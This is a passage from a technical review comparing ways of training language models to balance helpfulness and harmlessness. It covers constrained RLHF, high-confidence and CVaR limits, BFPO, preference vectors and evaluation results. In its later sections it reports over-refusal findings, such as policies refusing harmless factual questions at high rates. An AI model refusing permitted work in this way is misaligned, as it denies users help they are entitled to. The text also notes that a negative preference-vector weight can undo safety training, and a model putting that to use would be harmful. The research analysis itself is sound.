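In the ten-response example, the nine harmless responses now count as 0 and the harmful one as 20. The average is 2, so the harmless responses no longer cancel out the harmful one. The multiplier rises, up to a maximum, as long as any response has a positive cost, and it never falls. In the shoplifting example with λ = 1, the instructions score −2, the flat refusal −1 and the guided reply 1.5. The long lecture on theft, which scored highly under fixed weighting, now scores −5 because its very low cost no longer raises its score.

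Peng and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter Llama model with RePO and with Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the RePO model's responses safe, compared with 45.9% of the Safe RLHF model's. RePO also raised the average reward slightly, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

A penalty on each response depends more on where the cost model sets zero. If the model gives a harmless answer a cost of 0.8, RePO penalises that answer every time, and low costs on other responses cannot offset the mistake. Such errors could teach a policy to refuse prompts that merely sound dangerous.

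Pandit and colleagues also use the max function, but they average the costs before applying it. Their penalty is a fixed multiple of max(E[C] − d, 0), where d is the cost limit itself. The ten responses have an average cost of −0.7, so with a limit of zero the penalty is zero, even though one response is harmful. They chose this deliberately, arguing that a strict limit on every response would make training brittle because it would depend on the single worst violation.

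### Uncertainty about the average and the worst cases

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. A developer can only estimate a policy's average cost from a sample, so a policy may pass by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the policy under a stricter limit,

E[C] + K × S[C] ≤ τ,

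where S[C] is the standard deviation of the costs, K depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence, and τ is the limit. The finished policy then takes a safety test on prompts set aside from training. The developer calculates an upper bound on the average cost and accepts the policy only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

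At 90% confidence and a limit of zero, the ten responses fail this test because their standard deviation of 7.3 puts the upper bound on the average cost at about 2.5. If the developer tests 1,000 responses in the same proportions, the upper bound drops to about −0.4 and the policy passes, even though 100 of the responses have a cost of +20. The average is still below zero, and the larger sample makes it more certain.

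The standard deviation in the training limit discourages extreme harm scores, but it treats unusually harmless responses the same way as unusually harmful ones.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns a policy over the cost limit no more often than the developer specifies, provided that the sample averages follow a normal distribution and the prompts resemble those in real use. In 30 trials with a small model, it never returned a policy over the limit. They also ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met three. But they trained their cost model on rankings alone, so a score of zero does not mark where harm begins, and the guarantee is weaker for actual harm than for the cost score.

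A developer who cares most about preventing rare disasters can limit the average harm score of the worst responses, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the ten-response example, the worst half consists of the harmful response at +20 and four responses at −3, which average 1.6. The worst tenth is the harmful response alone, at +20. A limit on either average would reject this policy, even though its average over all ten responses passes.

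*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a method called RAD. RAD sorts the harm scores of the new policy and of a reference policy from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. The new policy must achieve a required total improvement over the reference, and the developer decides how much each part of the range counts toward that total. The developer can weight all positions equally or use CVaR weights, which count only the most harmful end.

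The choice of weights matters because the total includes positions where costs fall but ignores those where they rise. Suppose the reference policy has nine responses with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 10, and the new policy has nine at −3 and one at 20. With equal weights, the nine improvements give a weighted total of 2.7 and the increase from 10 to 20 subtracts nothing, so the policy meets a requirement of 2 even though its worst response has twice the cost. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the total is zero and the policy fails. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk holds only if such increases disappear, which they say typically happens by the end of training.

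In their experiments, putting more weight on the worst cases improved safety, with some loss of helpfulness. The cost model used in training rated 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the equally weighted version. The reward model gave the higher score more often to Safe RLHF's responses than to the CVaR version's. Some versions with less extreme weights were safer than Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

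### Combining the labels without reinforcement learning

All these methods need a policy to generate responses during training and models to score them. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, train directly on existing labelled pairs, as DPO does. Their method, BFPO, needs to know which response in a pair is more helpful and whether each one is safe. It turns these labels into a target:

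target = 1.5 × S(more helpful) − 0.5 × S(less helpful) − 0.5,

where S is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A positive target makes the more helpful response more likely relative to the other, and a negative target makes it less likely. Training minimises

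loss = (log[π(H) × π₀(L) / (π(L) × π₀(H))] − target / τ)²,

where H and L are the more and less helpful responses, π is the policy's probability for a response, π₀ is the starting model's, and τ controls the size of the change. With τ = 1, a target of −1 asks the policy to multiply the odds in favour of the less helpful response by about 2.7.

In the shoplifter example, the guided reply and the flat refusal each have a target lead of 1 over the instructions, and the guided reply has a target lead of 0.5 over the refusal. No policy can meet all three targets exactly, because a guided reply that leads the refusal by 0.5 must lead the instructions by 1.5 if the refusal leads them by 1. With equal weight on each pair, minimizing the squared loss puts the guided reply 0.33 ahead of the refusal and 1.17 ahead of the instructions, with the refusal 0.83 ahead of the instructions. The order is still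 guided reply, refusal, instructions.

BFPO favours the less helpful of two unsafe responses, on the view that a detailed harmful answer is worse than a vague one. It does not use the harmlessness ranking, so it has no direct measure of how severe the harm is.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their training target corresponds to maximising the product of safety and helpfulness, with a constant added to each so that neither can reduce the score to zero. The formula resembles OpenAI's, except that an unsafe response can still score above zero.

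The BFPO experiments used Mistral-7B, trained on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. When prompted for harmful content, the BFPO model gave harmless responses 95.2% of the time, compared with 39.7% for DPO trained on a simple mixture of the same data. Its AlpacaEval score for helpfulness was 13.3, compared with 14.7 for DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an earlier method that also uses a squared loss, reached 89.8% on harmlessness and 13.2 on helpfulness with the simple mixture. IPO therefore achieved most of BFPO's gain in harmlessness over DPO without using safety-based targets.

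### Changing the balance after training

With BFPO, as with a fixed weight, changing the trade-off means training the policy again. Liang and colleagues avoid this by combining models after training. They use DPO to train four versions of one base model. Two learn to prefer helpful or harmless responses. The other two learn from the same pairs with the labels reversed, so they prefer unhelpful or harmful responses. Subtracting the parameters of each reversed model from its counterpart gives a "preference vector", and the developer adds the two vectors to the base model:

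new model = base + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector.

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the helpful version and 0.48 in the unhelpful version. Its entry in the helpfulness vector is 0.53 − 0.48 = 0.05. If its entry in the harmlessness vector is −0.03, then setting a and b to 1 gives a new value of 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.52. Raising b to 2 lowers it to 0.49. The same arithmetic applies to every parameter. Changing a or b takes seconds, and developers can add another quality later by training two more models.

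GPT-4o rated this method's policy the most helpful for each of three base models. The most harmless policies came from Reward Soup, which trains one policy for each reward model and averages their parameters. The vectors offer no guarantee about average or worst-case cost, so a developer would have to test each new setting. They also make safety training easy to undo, since a negative value of b moves the model towards the harmful version.

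A 2026 method puts the weights in the prompt. In Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, the policy receives a request together with a weight for each quality and writes two responses. A separate reward model for each quality picks the better one, and training adds up the DPO losses according to the weights. If the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the two responses are the shoplifting instructions and the guided reply, the loss for this pair is

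−0.8 × log sigmoid(m) − 0.2 × log sigmoid(−m),

where m measures how far the policy has shifted towards the instructions since the start of training. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(m) = 0.8. With the weights reversed, it is lowest at 0.2, and the policy shifts towards the guided reply.

Xie and colleagues found that an earlier method of this type often gave similar responses under different weights. They added a second loss that makes a response written under one set of weights less likely under another, randomly chosen set. They report that this gave more control over the balance between qualities. But the method uses each reward model only to judge which response is better, so a huge difference in harm counts no more than a slight one. It therefore loses much of the information about severity that a cost model can provide.

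### Who sets the trade-off

In Safe RLHF, the developer chooses the limit on average cost. Dai and colleagues list the freedom to make this "subjective adjustment" during training as an advantage over a single overall label. Anyone can inspect the limit if the developer publishes it, but interpreting it is harder. A single response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being labelled "harmful", whereas an average of −3 could come from many different mixtures of harmless and harmful answers.

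In other methods, the choice is less visible because it is made outside the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour from ruling out requests for advice on wrongdoing to ruling out responses that would make wrongdoing materially easier. Under the new policy, a model can give a broad overview of common car-theft methods but no working instructions. Such a change can raise or lower thousands of safety scores while the multiplication stays the same. In BFPO, the researchers' own ranking of safe and unsafe responses determines the targets. Liang and colleagues object that a predefined ranking can introduce bias and may not suit other uses.

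Some researchers would leave the choice to whoever deploys or uses the model. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that developers using RAD could choose strict weights for a medical service and more permissive ones for a general assistant. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one policy that accepts a risk level with each request. At a level of 0.1, the policy optimises for the worst tenth of its possible responses, and at a level of 1, for all of them. They found that feeding the level into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it in the prompt. Their formula uses a single reward, so the user controls how much bad outcomes matter but not how the reward balances helpfulness against harm.

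Letting users choose the setting makes sense when they bear the risk, but less sense for the shoplifter, whose preferred setting would cost the shop money. A developer could let users choose within limits, but someone would still have to decide what those limits are.

### What an overall label can add

None of these arrangements uses the annotators' own views on the trade-off. Separate labels record that the shoplifting instructions are more helpful and the refusal more harmless, but not which one the annotator thinks the assistant should give. Suppose a novelist asks how thieves avoid shop detectives, and another user asks how to poison a neighbour. If annotators mark a full answer to either question as unsafe, they will label the answer more helpful and a refusal more harmless in both cases. Overall labels might differ sharply, because many people would answer the novelist and almost nobody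 would help the poisoner. Chittepu and colleagues note in the HC-RLHF paper that early systems with a single reward model learned such trade-offs from human preferences.

Severity grades and the cost model's scores can capture how much worse the poisoning answer is, but not how much harm people would accept in return for a useful answer. A developer who collects only separate labels has to make that judgement.

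The two kinds of label can work together. A developer could train the reward and cost models on separate labels, then use overall labels on the same pairs to estimate the weight:

P(A preferred overall) = sigmoid[(R(A) − R(B)) − ν × (C(A) − C(B))].

With the scores for the guided reply and the instructions, this becomes sigmoid(10ν − 1.5). If 73% of annotators prefer the guided reply overall, the expression in brackets is about 1 and ν is 0.25. If they split evenly, ν is 0.15, where the two replies tie under fixed weighting. A real estimate would use many pairs and add a factor for the scale of the scores.

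PKU-SafeRLHF has both kinds of label, so it could be used to make such an estimate. Ji and colleagues instead used the labels to train two policies, one with conventional RLHF on the overall labels and the other with Safe RLHF on the separate ones.

A weight estimated from overall labels would still have the faults of those labels. If some annotators put safety first and others helpfulness, a single ν would describe a compromise that may match few annotators' views. It would also depend on who the annotators were and what instructions they received.

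## What changes in the trained model

Researchers can test whether separate labels produce a better assistant by training one policy on overall labels and another on separate labels, then comparing their responses. A group at Peking University published three such comparisons in 2023 and 2024. The models had seven or eight billion parameters and are far less capable than current assistants, so their scores are only of historical interest. The comparisons are still useful evidence about labels because the later studies discussed below mostly vary the training method.

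### The 2023 comparisons

Ji and colleagues had the BeaverTails annotators also rank responses on helpfulness and harmlessness combined. They used these overall labels to fine-tune one copy of Alpaca-7B with PPO, and the separate labels to fine-tune another with Safe RLHF. They trained a third copy on Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 then compared each fine-tuned copy's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

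| Training | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels, Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Overall labels, PPO | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Anthropic's comparisons, PPO | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The separate-label policy's win rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the overall-label policy's on helpfulness and about 14 points higher on harmlessness. The two policies were not compared directly, but if the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these win rates, the separate-label policy would win roughly 76% of direct comparisons on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness.

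The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. Every win rate in the experiment is a multiple of 1/1,400, which is consistent with 700 prompts and ties counted as half a win. A different sample of that size would typically change each win rate by less than two percentage points. Variation between training runs could change them further, and the win rates don't measure that variation.

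The separate-label policy was also less reliable at higher temperatures, which make text generation more random. At a temperature of 1, it sometimes gave harmful answers, including advice to a user who asked about self-harm. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 made its responses much safer.

Dai and colleagues report a similar comparison using responses from the first round of Safe RLHF. Their overall-label policy became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than Safe RLHF's. This is probably not independent confirmation. The Safe RLHF and BeaverTails papers give identical test accuracies for the reward model's rankings and the cost model's safety judgements, so the separate-label policies probably learned from the same two models.

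The make-up of the data may explain why harmlessness lagged. In the published version of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues count 31,335 response pairs in the first round. Both responses were harmful in 44% of them, and only 15% contained one harmful and one harmless response. When both responses are harmful, only the safety labels record that neither is acceptable.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues' best-known result is a drop in harmful responses after three rounds of the whole process. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the trained model's responses after the third round.

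People and GPT-4 also compared responses from the different models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of g points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

The table shows the final policy's lead over Alpaca-7B and the win rate it implies.

| Judge | Helpfulness lead | Implied win rate | Harmlessness lead | Implied win rate |
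|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 363.86 | 89% | 237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% | 268.31 | 82% |

Besides separate labels, the final policy benefited from each round's fresh labels, newly trained scoring models and prompts from attacks on the current model. By the third round, both responses were harmless in 83% of pairs, up from 41% in the first. Harmfulness was already low by then, so the adaptive multiplier left more room for gains in helpfulness.

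Dai and colleagues tested overall labels only on the first round's responses. Three rounds of attacks and relabelling might also have made an overall-label policy much safer, so the fall to 2.45% reflects the combined effect of those rounds and the separate labels. Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee such a low rate elsewhere. In the RePO experiments described earlier, a three-billion-parameter model trained with it still gave unsafe responses more than half the time.

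### A smaller gap in 2024

PKU-SafeRLHF provides a closer comparison because its annotators gave the same pairs both overall labels and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three models, built on LLaMA-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained one version of each on the overall labels with PPO and another on the separate labels with Safe RLHF. The table shows how often each version beat its starting model.

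| Built on | Helpfulness, overall labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The policies trained with separate labels did better in all six comparisons, by at most six points. By the same Bradley-Terry estimate as before, they would win 56–61% of direct comparisons on helpfulness and 51–67% on harmlessness. The policies built on LLaMA-7B were nearly tied on harmlessness.

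The overall labels may have been better this time. Annotators gave them alongside the separate labels, after seeing each response's safety label and GPT-4's analysis. An annotator who has just judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately may combine them more carefully than one who gives only an overall preference. The new definition of helpfulness also favoured some lawful redirections, so the two criteria would conflict on fewer pairs.

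Ji and colleagues also trained the three models on BeaverTails' separate labels. The resulting policies won 75–79% of comparisons on helpfulness and 64–84% on harmlessness. They did worse on both criteria, for every starting model, than the policies trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's overall labels. Changing the dataset therefore made more difference here than separating the labels. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and guidelines, so this result doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

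Both versions of each model used the same learning rates, drift penalty and amount of data, so differences in these settings cannot explain the gain. It is less clear how the cost model was trained, because the printed formula for its loss contains only the safety labels, while another passage describes a ranking loss. If the formula is complete, the separate harmlessness preferences were not used in training, and the gain came from the separate helpfulness preferences, the safety labels and the adaptive multiplier.

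### What the comparisons isolate

Across the three projects, the researchers trained policies in three main ways.

| Policy | Labels | Scoring models | Training rule | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-label | One preference per pair | Reward model | PPO on one score | All three |
| Fixed-weight | Separate labels | Reward and cost models | PPO with a set ratio | Safe RLHF |
| Adaptive | Separate labels and safety labels | Reward and cost models | PPO with an adaptive multiplier | All three |

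The main results compare the overall-label policy with the adaptive one. The two differ in the preferences, the safety labels, the number of scoring models and the training rule, so a better result could come from any of these changes, or from several that help only in combination.

The fixed-weight policy makes it possible to separate the effects of two changes. Moving from overall labels to fixed weighting changes the labels and adds a cost model, but keeps the trade-off constant throughout training. Moving from fixed weighting to the adaptive rule changes how training uses the two scores. The adaptive rule also makes the safety labels more important. Adding five points to every cost would not change which responses fixed-weight training favors, but it would make the adaptive multiplier respond as if the policy had become much more harmful.

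In the classifier experiment described earlier, the better classifier-based policy was trained with an adaptive multiplier but no harmlessness ranking. It beat the overall-label policy on helpfulness, 74% to 65%, but lost on harmlessness, 64.5% to 68.6%. This suggests that an adaptive multiplier is not enough to improve harmlessness if the cost signal is poor.

### The test of seven fixed weights

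Dai and colleagues trained policies on the score R − νC, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared their responses with Alpaca-7B's. The policies gained helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness at weights of 0.01 and 0.5, and did the reverse at 5 and above. Those trained with weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes but still improved less than the policy trained with Safe RLHF.

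The fixed-weight policies had separate labels and two scoring models, so their shortfall must come from the training rule or the choice of weights. At least part of Safe RLHF's lead over the overall-label policy therefore probably comes from its adaptive rule, though how much is unknown. Dai and colleagues compare both the overall-label policy and the fixed-weight policies with Safe RLHF, but draw no conclusion about how they compare with each other. A fixed-weight policy that clearly beat the overall-label policy would be the best evidence that separate labels themselves help.

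The experiment may also understate how well a fixed weight can work. In theory, the best policy under a limit on average cost is also the best for some fixed weight, the value at which the multiplier would settle. If that value were 0.7, training with ν fixed at 0.7 would aim for the same policy as Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues tested 0.5 and 1 but no value in between.

Real training stops before it reaches the theoretical optimum, so an adaptive rule may still help by penalising harm heavily at first and less later. Researchers could test this by recording the multiplier's final value, then training a new policy with the multiplier fixed at that value from the start. If the two policies performed equally well, the adaptive rule's main benefit would be finding that value without several trial runs.

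### Judges and test prompts

Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness and harmlessness less strictly in their GPT-4 prompts than in their labels. For harmlessness, they instructed GPT-4 to give higher scores to responses that follow the user's instructions and provide harmless information, so a safe response could score higher by being more helpful. A guided reply to the shoplifter would score higher on harmlessness than a flat refusal partly because it is more useful.

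The helpfulness prompt listed qualities including accuracy, completeness, politeness, professionalism and reliable sources. Full shoplifting instructions should rank well above the guided reply under the BeaverTails guide, but a judge who values professional language might prefer the guided reply.

Human judges may have departed from the guide too. More than half of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful, and the final policy replaced nearly all of them with harmless ones. If those harmful responses had done what users asked, the final policy should have lost many comparisons on helpfulness, but people's ratings imply that it would win 89% of its helpfulness comparisons with Alpaca-7B. Alpaca-7B's harmful answers may have been poor, or the judges may have counted safe guidance as more helpful than helping with harm.

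The test prompts also favoured policies that handle harmful requests well. Dai and colleagues combined prompts written for their 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. The training prompts had a similar emphasis, with only 27–30% in each round unrelated to safety. A policy could do well on this test and still refuse to tell a novelist how shop detectives work. Neither the win rates nor the Elo ratings measure that kind of over-refusal.

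The three projects share several authors, including Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai (also credited as Josef Dai) and Yaodong Yang. They also share much of their code, annotation method and terminology. Their similar results show that one group could improve several small models with its own method. Another group, using different annotators, a different guide and different test prompts, might find a different gap.

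### What other groups found

Liang and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF to compare Safe RLHF with other ways of using separate labels. One of these, which they call DPO-safe-first, keeps the annotators' separate judgements but not the separate scores. It combines the two labels into a single preference, ranking the more helpful response first if both are safe and the more harmless one first otherwise. For the shoplifter, this puts the guided reply first, the flat refusal second and the instructions last.

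They also tested Reward Soup with a fixed balance, averaging its helpfulness and harmlessness policies equally. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, with helpfulness before harmlessness.

| Starting model | Safe RLHF | Reward Soup | DPO-safe-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.55 / 8.65 | 5.34 / 6.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.94 / 8.44 | 5.81 / 8.60 | 5.60 / 6.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.40 / 8.47 | 4.90 / 8.70 | 4.90 / 6.31 |

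Reward Soup scored higher than Safe RLHF on harmlessness for all three models and on helpfulness for two. When human judges ranked responses from four methods, Reward Soup won 38.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 58.6% on harmlessness, compared with 31.8% and 55.0% for Safe RLHF. These results provide no evidence that an adaptive balance beats a fixed one, although Reward Soup averages model parameters rather than weighting two scores during training.

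Safe RLHF was much more harmless than DPO-safe-first, but keeping the scores separate may not be the only reason, because the two methods also use different training algorithms. Safe RLHF uses PPO with learned scoring models, while DPO-safe-first trains directly on the labelled pairs. Most of the results also come from single runs, and Liang and colleagues were testing both methods as baselines for their own.

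Using separate rewards for helpfulness and safety does not guarantee a better policy. In the BFPO experiments with Mistral-7B, Zhang and colleagues included a method that combines two such rewards. Its policy scored 10.8 on AlpacaEval and gave harmless responses 64.9% of the time, while IPO on simply mixed data scored 13.2 and gave harmless responses 89.8% of the time.

### Tests of over-refusal

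Liang and colleagues also measured how often policies refused questions from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that rarely call for a refusal. Safe RLHF refused 21.2% of them, Reward Soup 18.9% and DPO-safe-first 6.7%. Safe RLHF had an advantage in harmlessness, but it made about three times as many unnecessary refusals as the single-preference method, DPO-safe-first.

The training algorithm may account for much of this difference. Liang and colleagues built their preference vectors with both DPO and PPO, using the same separate labels. The policies refused 10% to 26% of the questions with DPO, depending on the starting model, and 70% to 83% with PPO. They suspect that reinforcement learning pushes the policy too far towards high harmlessness scores. If so, separate labels do not prevent over-refusal, and measuring their effect on it requires holding the algorithm constant.

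More recent tests, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench has a large set of these prompts, a harder subset of about 1,000 and a separate set of toxic prompts. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes an evaluation that uses the hard and toxic sets and detects refusals by matching fixed text patterns. The paper cautions that refusal rates do not establish whether the remaining answers are safe or helpful. For example, a model that gives the novelist a vague, useless answer would pass a refusal test.

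*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) addresses this by asking an AI judge separately for the probability that a response contains harmful content, the probability that it refuses, and a helpfulness score on a five-level scale. Its definition of refusal includes lecturing, deflecting and answering only a sanitised version of the question. The flat refusal and the guided reply to the shoplifter would both count as refusals, but their helpfulness scores could still differ.

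### Stronger models and newer training data

OpenAI's work on safe completions comes closest to testing separate scores on current assistants. Yuan and colleagues asked outside reviewers to compare models given safe-completion training with models given refusal training, both in a controlled experiment and in production. The reviewers, applying their own values, found the safe-completion models substantially more useful and better balanced overall. Safety ratings also improved, especially for severe harm. But the controlled experiment compared two kinds of safety training, neither of which used overall human labels, so it supports rewarding safe help but doesn't show that separate human labels are necessary.

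*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tested whether training a policy with DPO on one objective after another erases what it learned earlier. It reports that harmlessness learned from PKU-SafeRLHF remained stable, whereas training on Anthropic's two datasets led to partial losses. PKU-SafeRLHF labels the same response pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Anthropic's datasets contain different kinds of request. The stability could also reflect how often PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators preferred the same response on both criteria.

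Some developers now resolve the conflict when they build the preference pairs. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia paired safe responses with unsafe ones on harmful prompts and marked the safe response as better. On safe prompts, it paired a real answer with an unnecessary refusal and marked the answer as better. Five open models generated the responses, and filters removed those that did not fit their intended role.

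Each pair has only one preference, but what the reward model learns from it depends on the prompt. The model can learn to prefer a refusal when someone asks how to shoplift and an answer when someone asks how to organise a shop. This approach needs no separate labels as long as the developer can sort the prompts correctly. It offers less guidance on the novelist's question because the right choice there depends on what each response contains. A general account of shop security might be fine, while a tested method of theft might not be.
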